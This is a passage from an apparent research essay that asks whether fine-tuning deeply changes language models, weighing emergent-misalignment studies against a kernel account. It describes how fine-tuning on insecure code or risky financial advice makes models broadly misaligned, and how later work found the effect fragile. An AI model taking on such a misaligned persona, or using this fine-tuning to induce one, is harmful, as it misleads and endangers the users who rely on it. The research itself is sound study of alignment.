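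A model can also represent information that its output doesn't reflect, and the survival argument depends on this distinction. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a response. In aligned models, a linear classifier could use the hidden states at those tokens to separate harmful from harmless responses, and the separation was greater when the tokens were inserted later. The hidden state at the last generated token separated them much less clearly. Because these models had already been aligned, this doesn't show that the base models represented harm in the same way.

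### Emergent misalignment

The strongest apparent evidence that fine-tuning changes models deeply comes from training that makes them misaligned. Betley and colleagues (2025) reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code became misaligned on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment, while models fine-tuned on matched control datasets did not. Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect by training a single rank-one LoRA update and reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behavior during training. Other researchers found that models fine-tuned in different ways converge on similar directions, and that features resembling a "toxic persona" predict the misalignment.

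Under a kernel account, fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can change a model's answers to unrelated questions. Training on bad financial advice changes the answer to a general question by a weighted sum of the kernel values between the training examples and that question, and those values need not be small. Tomihari's finding that different prompts have similar hidden representations makes large spillovers plausible. But the kernel view doesn't predict that the spillover will look like a coherent bad character. If persona features come from pretraining, fine-tuning may only be strengthening something the model already represents, which would fit the survival claim well.

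Linear training can also produce an abrupt change in behavior. Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer start at −8 and rise by 0.05 per step. The chance of such an answer stays below 10% for the first 116 steps and passes 90% by step 204. A judge that counts only answers that score below a cut-off can make the jump look even sharper.

A turn in the path of the weights does not prove that features changed. Once training with a fixed kernel has fitted the directions with large eigenvalues, the weights move mainly along slower ones, so the path can bend by up to a right angle. A transition counts against the kernel view only if it appears in the scores or the tangent features, and faster than the starting kernel allows.

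Later work also casts doubt on the transition. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. Training alternated between the two kinds of answer in three phases. They ran the experiment once with a single rank-one LoRA update and once with rank-32 updates throughout the model. At every 25th saved checkpoint, the model answered eight harmless questions 50 times each, and another language model judged the answers.

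Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment. They also found a jump in the direction of the LoRA weights at about step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't coincide with the rise in misaligned answers or recur in later phases. The weights kept changing direction irregularly whether the model was getting better or worse.

Rao and colleagues' most useful result came from a mistake in the data. At first, 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and it then resisted a second round of risky advice, as if the training had a lasting effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the model could be misaligned again. They conclude that current evidence overstates how robust the phenomenon is, though they tested one model and mainly one dataset.

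If all phases use the same inputs and run to convergence, the kernel regression solution for each phase depends only on the original model and that phase's targets. Kernel regression therefore predicts that training on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again will end exactly where the first phase did. The results with matched lengths are roughly consistent with this. But the phases lasted only about 700 steps, and the inputs weren't strictly the same, because each token's context includes the answer so far.

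A return to the starting point wouldn't prove kernel behavior either. The two-weight network trained from output 1 to output 4 and back ends at its original weights, although its kernel quadrupled on the way. One would have to measure the tangent features at each stage, which takes few computing resources in this set-up. A single rank-one update has at most tens of thousands of trainable parameters, so one could store the tangent features of thousands of answers at every checkpoint and see whether they change when the model's behavior does.
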